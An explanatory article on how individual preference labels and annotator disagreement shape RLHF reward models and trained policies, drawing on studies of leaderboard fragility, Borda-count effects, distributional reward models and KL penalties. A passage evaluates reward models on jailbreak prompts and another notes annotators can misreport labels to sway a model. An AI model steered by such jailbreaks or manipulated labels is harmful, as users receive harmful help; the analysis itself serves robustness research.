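Suppose the loan question has a third response, C, which tells the user to bet the savings on a horse. Of 100 annotators who compare A with C, 99 choose A, and of another 100 who compare B with C, 98 choose B. Nobody compares A with B. The odds of A against C are 99 to 1 and those of C against B are 2 to 98, so the predicted odds of A against B are about 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. If one of the 99 had chosen C instead, the prediction would be exactly 50 per cent. If nobody had chosen C over A, the reward gap between A and C would have no finite value, and the predicted preference for A over B would rise towards certainty until a penalty or the end of training stopped it.

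Almost everyone prefers both A and B to C, the bet, but that agreement gives the model very little information about which of the two is better. The model has to subtract one large gap from another, and one or two dissenting labels determine each gap. By the measure above, the 200 comparisons with C give the gap between A and B a resistance of about 0.66, while three direct comparisons of A with B would give it up to 0.75. A developer who wants to know which of two good responses people prefer should therefore compare them directly instead of comparing each with a bad one.

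The probabilities in this case, 0.99 for A over C and 0.02 for C over B, come from Xu and Kankanhalli's example. They imagine two models trained on the same data that learn slightly different values for the first probability, 0.9999 and 0.9801, because of randomness or different training settings. Their formula then gives probabilities of about 0.995 and 0.50 for A over B. The paper prints the first result as 0.96 in the example and 0.95 later, but the odds are 9,999 times 2/98, or about 204 to 1, which gives 0.995. The effect is therefore slightly larger than the paper reports.

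The effect requires two strong preferences in opposite directions. If 99 per cent of annotators preferred A to C and 98 per cent preferred C to B, A would beat B more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and one changed label would make no practical difference. Xu and Kankanhalli calculate from their formula that a change in one probability changes the prediction by more than twice as much for about 7 per cent of all possible combinations of the two probabilities, and by more than ten times as much for about 0.3 per cent.

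Real reward models don't spread their predictions evenly over those combinations. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two of them on 8,552 comparisons from Anthropic's test data. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave the annotator's choice a probability of at least 99 per cent in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent of cases for a smaller model from the OpenAssistant project. The Nvidia model also gave that choice a probability below 5 per cent in 14 per cent of cases. If a developer trained it further on these comparisons, the labels in that 14 per cent would each start with a weight above 0.95. Some of those labels may be errors, and others may reflect a difference between Anthropic's crowdworkers and the people whose preferences the model had learned.

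The formula describes the Bradley-Terry model. To see whether trained language models behave similarly, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, 99 per cent of labels comparing the first two animals preferred the first. The share preferring the second to the third varied from 0 to 100 per cent in five-point steps, and no label compared the first with the third. They trained every version three times and queried each trained model for its preference 200 times.

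Small changes in the data sometimes moved the model's preferences from near 0 to near 100 per cent. The formula predicts such jumps. When the preference for the second animal over the third rises from 0 to 5 per cent, the predicted preference for the first over the third rises from 0 to 84 per cent. Another language model, Zephyr-7B-alpha, gave similar results. When the researchers replaced the 99 per cent preference with an even split, the untested preference changed more gradually.

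But some of the large shifts occurred where the formula predicts no special sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the models' existing biases or difficulties in optimisation might explain these shifts. The experiments also changed 5% of the labels at a time, so they support the claim that strong preferences can make training unstable but don't measure the effect of a single label. The analysis wouldn't apply to people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

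Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers face a trade-off between representing very strong preferences accurately and keeping other predictions stable. They suggest that accepting the instability may make sense for a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow area, while a general-purpose model may do better with weaker preferences. They also show mathematically that models of whole rankings have fewer highly sensitive regions than models of pairs. However, rankings cost more to collect, and the experiments didn't test ranking models.

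Labels also affect unlabelled pairs because the same network scores all responses. Consider a simple reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, such as length or the number of figures in a response. Write δ for the difference between the features of the preferred response and those of the rejected one. One training step on that comparison adds η σ(−m) δ to the feature weights, where η is the step size. The margin of another pair, with feature difference δ′, then changes by

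$$\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,(\delta \cdot \delta')$$

The dot product δ · δ′ is large when the two pairs differ in similar ways. If the annotator with the loan question picked the two-sentence answer over a longer one, the step also raises the scores of short answers to other questions. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) follows this effect through DPO training, and its equations also link the margins of different comparisons through the similarity of their internal representations. The effect of an outlier label therefore spreads to other questions, but thousands of labels on those questions can also counteract it.

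### Extreme scores and mild ones

With scores, an annotator can move a model's prediction further by giving a more extreme rating. Suppose five people rate a response on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0. A model that minimises squared error will predict the average, 3.2. If the last person had given a 3, it would have predicted 3.8. The slope of the squared error grows with the distance between the rating and the prediction, so each point the fifth person takes off lowers the prediction by another 0.2.

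Suppose the same five people compare this response with another that they would all rate 3.5. Four prefer the first response and one prefers the second, which gives a fitted gap of log 4, or 1.39. The gap is the same whether the dissenter would have rated the first response 0 or 3. This means an annotator can't strengthen a single comparison by exaggerating, but it also means someone who has noticed a dangerous error has no more influence than someone who mildly dislikes the tone.

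Bai and colleagues gave equal weight to every comparison they kept, although they had recorded how strong each preference was. Weighting strong preferences more heavily would have taught the reward model more about serious faults, but it would also have given more influence to an annotator who always reported the strongest preference.

### Rare topics and small groups of annotators

The effect of changing one label is inversely proportional to the number of labels. With 100 evenly split labels, one switch moves the reward gap by 0.04, but with ten it moves the gap by 0.41. A common question about Python has thousands of similar comparisons in the data, while a question about an unusual inheritance rule might have only one or two. The reward model must then rely on a few people's choices or on patterns from unrelated questions.

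The labels on a rare topic may also all come from one person. In Bai and colleagues' project, crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, so a subject that came up in only one conversation would have about four labels, all from the same crowdworker.

When Bai and colleagues reviewed their crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80 per cent of the data, an average of around 4 per cent each. If the same pattern held across the project's base dataset of about 86,000 comparisons, they supplied about 3,400 each on average. The researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

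One unusual annotator in a small group can affect a reward model far more than one unusual label. Suppose 25 people each supply 4 per cent of the labels, and one of them always rejects a kind of response that the others always prefer. The votes split 96 to 4, which gives a fitted reward gap of 3.2. With one such dissenter among 1,000 equal contributors, the gap would be 6.9. Collecting more labels equally from the same 25 people makes the fit more precise but doesn't reduce the dissenter's share.

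Small groups also leave out many kinds of people. In a survey of 28 crowdworkers whom Bai and colleagues had chosen to keep working with, none was 55 or older. A reward model trained only on their labels for questions about retirement would have had no labels from anyone near the usual retirement age.

### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Many public leaderboards rank AI systems with the Bradley-Terry model and release their votes, so researchers can measure how much a few labels matter. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They used influence functions to estimate which votes mattered most, then removed those votes and refitted the scores. Refitting confirmed every change they report, but the method may miss smaller sets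 that would also change the ranking.

On Chatbot Arena, deleting two of 57,477 votes (0.003 per cent) changed which model came first. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five, and deleting just one changed which of two models came tenth.

| Leaderboard | Votes deleted to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
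| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The two decisive Chatbot Arena votes were the kind of label that should have a large effect, according to the gradient calculation. One of the two leading versions of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, once to Vicuna-13B and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Deleting these two defeats raised that version's score enough to swap the order of the two leaders, though the paper is inconsistent about which one originally led.

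The researchers asked GPT-5.1, a later AI model, to compare the responses, and it judged that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer in both cases. One prompt was a request for challenging C++ projects for a student's CV. GPT-4 suggested projects suited to the language, while the weaker model listed more general ideas such as chatbots and image recognition. The voter may have clicked carelessly, or a student could have found the general ideas more appealing.

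A search for the most damaging deletions doesn't show what ordinary variation would do. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1 per cent of Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the top-ranked model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, the top-ranked model stayed the same in all 100.

The top two models on Chatbot Arena also had almost equal scores, which is largely why deleting two votes was enough to change their order. Their scores may have changed very little. When the researchers removed every match involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required deleting 38 votes. When they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it required deleting 63.

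Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. Annotator expertise can't be the whole explanation, since AI judges on the same benchmark also produced a much more stable ranking than the other leaderboards did. MT-bench compares only six models, so wider gaps between their scores could also explain part of the difference.

These results don't directly measure how fragile reward models are. A leaderboard fits one score per AI system from thousands of votes, while a reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen, and it may have far fewer relevant labels for many of them. But little is lost if a reward model puts two nearly equal responses in the wrong order. A small shift in its scores matters more if it changes whether a good response ranks above a harmful one, and leaderboard positions can't show whether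 that happens.

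## What does one reward model learn from people who want different things?

Suppose that 90 per cent of a chatbot's users value response A at 1 and response B at 0.9, while the other 10 per cent value A at 0 and B at 1. On average A is worth 0.90 and B 0.91, so B is slightly better for users as a whole. But if everyone votes for the response they value more, A wins 90 per cent of the votes. A reward model trained on those votes scores A higher by log 9, or about 2.2.

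The votes record which response each person prefers, but not by how much. For example, suppose 90 of 100 users prefer A and would each gain 0.1 from getting it, while the other 10 prefer B and would each gain 1. A gets more votes, but B has the larger total gain, 10 compared with 9.

Adding up values like this assumes that a point on one person's scale is worth as much as a point on another's, which economists and philosophers have long disputed. But even someone who wouldn't add the values up may want to know whether the losing side is mildly annoyed or badly harmed, and the votes don't record this.

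### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. In the example above, the hidden context is the group each user belongs to. It could also be the annotator's mood, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful response or the less harmful one.

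In a hypothetical example, the developer of a college-admissions chatbot asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

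Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. For responses, the Borda count is the average probability of winning a comparison:

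$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

The proof starts from the fact that, at the best fit, the upward and downward pushes on each score cancel out. For response $a$ this means

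$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

The left side is the number of wins the fitted scores predict for $a$ if it meets every other response once. The right side is its average number of wins in the data. If $a$ has a higher score than $b$, the model predicts that $a$ does better than $b$ against every third response and wins more than half of their direct comparisons. So $a$ has a higher predicted total than $b$, and because predicted and actual totals match, it also has a higher actual total. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a penalty on large scores doesn't change this order.

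Their example of how the Borda count differs from average value has three alternatives, which we can call a joke, a plain answer and a stock reply.

| Response | Value to 60% of people | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Plain answer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Stock reply | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

The joke has the highest average value, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to each of the other two replies. But the plain answer has a higher Borda count because 90 per cent prefer it to the stock reply. A fitted Bradley-Terry model gives the stock reply a score of 0, the joke 1.03 and the plain answer 1.17. These scores imply that 54 per cent of people prefer the plain answer to the joke, but 60 per cent actually prefer the joke. Pooling votes can therefore produce a ranking that goes against a majority's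 preference, as well as a minority's.

The joke's fans could change this result by misreporting their preferences. If just over one in six of them claimed to prefer the stock reply to the plain answer, the plain answer's Borda count would fall below the joke's. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward such misreporting, so annotators who want to influence a model may have a reason to label dishonestly.

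The Borda count also limits the effect of extreme preferences, because it replaces how much each person values a response with the share of alternatives it beats for that person. This hurts the students who badly need the grant information, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Some kinds of hidden context do little harm to the learned ranking. If the hidden context adds independent random noise with the same distribution to people's values for every response, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. A constant rate of misclicks also leaves the Borda order unchanged, since it moves every win rate towards one half in the same proportion. But the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average value when people disagree much more about some responses than about others.

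When people want different things, no algorithm can always determine from votes alone which response has the higher average value. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so even unlimited votes can't distinguish them.

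In practice people also choose inconsistently, especially on close pairs, and this preserves some information about how strong their preferences are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this by giving each person their own Bradley-Terry model. A person chooses A over B with probability σ(s × how much more they value A than B), where s measures how decisively people choose. In the 90-10 example with s = 1, A gets 49.9 per cent of votes, so B narrowly wins. With s = 10, people follow small preferences more reliably, and A gets 66 per cent.

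Gölz and colleagues prove a limit on how much this helps. If there are many alternatives, values lie between 0 and 1, s is 5, and each person makes one comparison, no voting rule can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best possible average value. For RLHF without a KL penalty, they prove a guarantee of only about 16 per cent. These figures describe populations chosen to make the rules fail, and real users may be much easier to satisfy.

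### The effect of which responses are compared

The Borda theorem assumes that developers compare every pair equally often, but they usually compare whatever responses their models produce. Gölz and colleagues explain that each opponent then counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. In the three-response example, the reward model ranks the joke above the plain answer only if stock replies make up less than a quarter of the responses drawn for comparison. With more stock replies, the plain answer ranks above the joke because it beats them so reliably, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

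A small group can benefit from this imbalance. Suppose 90 per cent of people value response X at 1, Y at 0.25 and Z at 0, while the other 10 per cent value Z at 1 and both X and Y at 0. The average value is 0.225 for Y and 0.10 for Z. With s = 4, Y beats X in 9 per cent of comparisons, but Z beats X in 11 per cent because the minority strongly prefers it. If more than 88 per cent of the sampled responses are X, these rare wins over X determine the order, and the reward model ranks Z above Y.

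Gölz and colleagues use a more extreme version of this case in a proof, where the minority is tiny and the average value of the wrongly ranked response is exponentially smaller as s grows. The mistake matters most when the policy can't produce X, for instance because the KL penalty for doing so is too large. Gölz and colleagues also warn that Chatbot Arena's rankings may be sensitive to this problem, because the site deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often.

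Duplicates have a similar effect, since ten nearly identical stock replies count as ten opponents. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes a population of three groups in which adding an exact copy of one response moves another response from second place to first. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a weighted version of the training loss can keep the scores stable when a developer adds near-duplicates, as long as people's votes differ only slightly between similar responses.

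### Giving each response a range of scores

An ordinary reward model gives the joke one score, which hides that some people love it and others dislike it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response. The distribution is meant to show how the response's value varies with the hidden context.

In the simpler version, the network has two outputs for each response, a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. To predict a comparison, the method imagines drawing one score from each response's normal distribution and asks how often the first is higher:

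$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{v_a + v_b}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. If $a$'s mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.25, the formula predicts that 92 per cent of labels will favour $a$. If both variances are 4, it predicts 64 per cent. Training adjusts the means and variances to make the observed labels as probable as possible, just as it adjusts single scores in the Bradley-Terry model.

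Estimating the variances takes many pairs of responses, because for any one pair, a small difference in means can predict the same split as a large variance. For example, the joke wins about 60 per cent of the time against both a good response and a poor one. That is hard to explain with a single score, but a wide distribution of scores would easily produce it.

The second version gives each response a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores instead of assuming a normal distribution, so it can represent a response that one group scores high and another scores low. To predict a comparison, it adds up the probabilities of every combination in which the first response scores higher, counting ties as half.

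Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. They gave each alternative a number between 0 and 1. If the number was below 0.8, everyone valued the alternative at that number. If it was 0.8 or higher, a hidden coin toss made the alternative worth either twice the number or nothing. The average value therefore always equals the number, yet an alternative worth 0.9 on average has the same Borda count as one worth 0.4. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, and the distributional model correctly predicted a large variance for the alternatives above 0.8.

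### A test on jailbreaks

They then tested a more realistic conflict, using the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Annotators had judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. In the original data, a reward model could predict the standard from the prompt, because harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels. They therefore had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63 per cent of the time.

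The researchers trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate in the table is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its scores matched human annotators' judgments about which of two responses to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

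| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

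The cautious versions rank each response by the first percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean. A harmful response may have a high average score because it is helpful, but its scores also vary widely because it does badly on harmlessness. Ranking by a low percentile then puts a safe response ahead.

Distributional models that ranked responses by their means did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from ranking cautiously. The cautious model with ten score levels made 25 harmful choices, compared with the ordinary model's 47. The cautious mean-and-variance model made 38, and its difference of nine from the ordinary model could be chance. The experiment only tested how reward models rank existing responses and did not train a chatbot on their scores.

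Ranking responses cautiously, by a low percentile of their predicted value, can penalise the wrong ones. Suppose 90 per cent of people value a response at 0 and 10 per cent value it at 5. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so a normal distribution fitted to these values has a first percentile of about −3. The response would therefore rank below one that everyone values at 0, even though nobody would be worse off with it. A model with ten score levels can avoid this mistake if it learns the right distribution, but it would still mark down a response that a few people strongly dislike. That protects against harmful advice but also gives a small group something close to a veto.

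The method can also summarise how much hidden context a dataset contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate $r^2$, the variance of the mean scores across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. For the mean-and-variance model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combined data. For the model with ten score levels, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models gave the lowest $r^2$ for the combined data, which does contain the most hidden context. But their figures for the same labels differ too much for 1 − $r^2$ to be read as the actual share of disagreement.

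### Can reward models recognise a divided pair?

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on real disagreements from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first on one combined label per pair and then on every annotator's label, and evaluated them on 500 new examples from each dataset.

A reward model becomes less confident overall when it is trained on all the annotators' labels instead of only the majority's. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average probability of 79 per cent when the annotators agreed on a winner, and 66 per cent when most of them called a tie. Training on all the labels lowered these figures to 67 and 58 per cent. On HelpSteer2, the figures fell from 75 and 67 per cent to 72 and 63 per cent.

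Training on all the labels did not teach the models which pairs were divisive. Zhang and colleagues found that the models' predictions on divided pairs remained similar to those on agreed pairs. One of their HelpSteer2 models predicted ratings instead of comparisons. When it trained on combined ratings, the average gap between its predicted ratings for two responses was 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on divided pairs and 0.86 on ties. On pairs where annotators had significantly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34. The model was therefore somewhat less decisive on divided pairs than on agreed ones, but more decisive on the sharpest conflicts than on divided pairs in general.

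Single scores can't represent such a conflict, because two similar scores could also mean that everyone finds the responses equally good.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a model recognises pairs of responses over which annotators sharply disagree. AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without sharp disagreement, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models that give each response a single score, the researchers treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement.

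| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Rating prediction, combined ratings | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Rating prediction, all ratings | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, original method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
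| Mean and variance, revised method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The original method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, detected conflicts slightly better than chance, but it was much worse at predicting which response annotators preferred. Zhang and colleagues revised it to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to match the whole spread of labels on a pair. They also took into account that an annotator who likes one response will probably like a similar one. The last model in the table predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5, and treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

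Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16 in AUROC over standard reward models, from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref. The best single-score model they tested there, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached 0.494, so the gain over it is smaller. At an AUROC of 0.615, the revised model would put a divisive pair and an ordinary one in the wrong order almost four times in ten. It could help a developer choose pairs to check, but it would miss too many conflicts to replace asking several people.

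The researchers used the rating model in this way on WildBench, a set of test prompts on which an AI judge scores chatbots. They read the 50 prompts that the model rated most divisive. For 21 of these, one response complied and another refused, and the judge always preferred the one that complied. A chatbot would lose points on all 21 if it refused whenever some users thought it should.

### Disagreement or ignorance?

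A reward model might predict a wide range of scores for a response because people disagree about it, or because the training data included few similar responses. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not remove the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the variances their models predict to represent only hidden context. With limited data, though, a model extrapolates both the mean and the variance for an unfamiliar response, and its output does not show how reliable the variance estimate is.

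Some newer methods estimate disagreement between people separately from uncertainty caused by limited data. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that add upper and lower bounds to each score to show this uncertainty. The models separately predict the share of people who prefer each response. A model could therefore predict an even split with either high or low confidence.

Another approach compares the predictions of several reward models. *AERO* (2026), which is about choosing comparisons to label, builds on a standard calculation that uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a vote is. The calculation takes the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions. If every model predicts a 50-50 split, both terms are 1 bit and the difference is zero, so the uncertainty comes from the voters. If half the models give A a 99 per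 cent chance and half give it 1 per cent, the average is again 50-50, but the difference is about 0.92 bits. In that case the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models, and another label would be useful.

This works only if the models make different predictions where they lack knowledge. Models trained on the same data can share a blind spot and make the same wrong prediction with high confidence. The estimates of ambiguity and of the model's ignorance can also overlap. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), which used images of facial expressions, the estimate of ambiguity had a correlation of 0.66 with disagreement among human annotators, and the estimate of ignorance had a correlation of 0.59. A high estimate of ignorance may therefore partly reflect disagreement among annotators.

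Developers can measure disagreement more directly by asking several people to rate the same response. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement by the spread across repeated human ratings and model uncertainty by the spread across several models, then lowers the score when either is large. This may be a sensible way to avoid errors, but it treats a response that people disagree about like one the model is uncertain about, and so favours uncontroversial answers.

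Repeated labels on part of the data may be enough to train a model that predicts disagreement elsewhere. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which is not about reward models, the estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with human disagreement when training included labels for it, and 0.52 when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues also found that their revised model, which learned from the spread of labels on each pair, recognised conflicts better than the original method. But they changed several other things too, so it's unclear from their experiment how much of the improvement came from the repeated labels.

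## How do outlying labels affect the trained policy?

Training a policy on a reward model's scores can turn a modest difference in score into a very large difference in how often the policy writes each response. As a result, training can almost eliminate a response that one annotator in ten prefers, or make a response that two people chose by mistake the policy's usual answer.

### How a minority answer disappears

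In the loan example, training with β = 1 preserved the annotators' split and a smaller β exaggerated it. The exaggeration is far greater when the split is more lopsided. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often and 90 per cent of annotators prefer B, which gives a score gap of log 9, or about 2.2. The trained policy's odds of writing B rather than A are nine to one with β = 1, but 9 to the tenth power, or about 3.5 billion, to one with β = 0.1.

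Even a near tie among annotators can lead to a one-sided policy. If 51 per cent of annotators prefer B, the policy produces B 60 per cent of the time with β = 0.1 and 98 per cent with β = 0.01.

The KL penalty does little to stop the policy from dropping A, because dropping one of two answers changes the KL divergence only slightly. If the policy goes from writing A half the time to never writing it, the divergence rises by log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, the penalty rises by 0.07 points, while the average score rises by 1.1.

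Some developers have used much smaller penalties. Bai and colleagues, for example, set β to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. But the formula describes the policy that training would produce if it ran to completion. Developers usually stop earlier, so real policies are less extreme than such a small β implies.

### When the starting model is lopsided

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it preference collapse when a trained model virtually disregards a minority preference. They focus on a different cause, the reference policy, whose own habits carry over into the result:

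$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} \times \left(\frac{\text{share preferring } B}{\text{share preferring } A}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table applies this formula to the pair on which annotators prefer B by 9 to 1.

| Odds of B to A in the reference policy | Trained policy, β = 1 | Trained policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 891 to 1 | 345 billion to 1 |
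| 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 1 to 99 | 1 to 11 | 35 million to 1 |

If the reference policy strongly favours A, training with β = 1 produces a policy that mostly writes A, even though only one annotator in ten prefers it. A reference policy that strongly favours one response can therefore suppress the majority's choice as well as the minority's. Lowering β restores the majority's choice but almost eliminates A. Both outcomes are possible even if the reward model predicts everyone's votes perfectly.

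Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities that the reference policy gave the two responses. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's predictions were much more evenly spread.

They suspect length is partly responsible. A language model calculates the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a response with 20 extra tokens is about 87 times less probable.

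However, these are probabilities of exact wordings. A model can recommend paying off a loan in thousands of ways, and their combined probability may be close to that of recommending investment even if two particular answers differ enormously in probability. The measurement therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped expressing a point of view. Xiao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99 per cent. That is closer to evidence about opinions, but it doesn't show that the reference policy caused this skew.

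### Matching the split between annotators

To preserve the annotators' split, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its responses are more varied. This objective is equivalent to the usual one with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every response the same probability. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so a response that scores log 9 higher than another is 9 times as likely.

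The bonus would also encourage nonsense if it applied to every possible string of text. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply it only to responses whose probability under the reference policy is above a chosen threshold, and use an ordinary KL penalty for the rest.

The table shows how far each trained model's relative preference between two responses was from the reward model's prediction, measured as a KL divergence, for the settings behind the headline results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the model finds its own text, and a lower value usually means more fluent writing.

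| Model | Method | Mismatch | Average length in tokens | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Preference matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | KL penalty | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Preference matching | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The mismatch fell by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT. The reduction depended on the settings, and with β = 0.1 it was at most 13 per cent for Llama. A mismatch of 1.57 is still large. If the reward model predicted an even split, a policy that completely ignored one side would have a mismatch of only 0.69.

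The responses became more than twice as long, and entropy fell even though the method was supposed to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the model on responses that were already probable under the reference model. They used a reward model to compare the trained models and didn't ask people whether the answers represented their preferences better.

Even a policy that matched the annotators' split exactly would have drawbacks. Suppose nine in ten users prefer B and the rest prefer A, the same split as among the annotators. A policy that always writes B gives 90 per cent of users the answer they prefer. One that writes B nine times in ten does so for only 82 per cent, and users who prefer A still get B most of the time. A model that asked what they wanted or explained both options would serve those users better. If the annotators' votes for A were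 misclicks, matching the split would preserve a bad answer in a tenth of responses.

### How two mistakes become the usual answer

Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers to the loan question recommends an obscure investment product. Only two comparisons in a dataset of 100,000 include such an answer, and in both, the annotator mistakenly chose it over an ordinary one. With a penalty of 0.05 times the square of the score gap, these two labels give the product answer a score about 2.1 points higher than an ordinary one's.

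If all the other answers share the same score, a policy trained with β = 1 recommends the product about 0.8 per cent of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so more than 97 per cent of the time, so two labels, or 0.002 per cent of the dataset, have determined the model's usual answer.

If both annotators had instead rejected the product by mistake, the policy would have recommended it almost never rather than rarely, and few users would have noticed. Overrating a response by mistake can therefore do much more damage than underrating one that has good alternatives. The same asymmetry hurts minorities, because a response that only they prefer gets a low score and the policy stops producing it.

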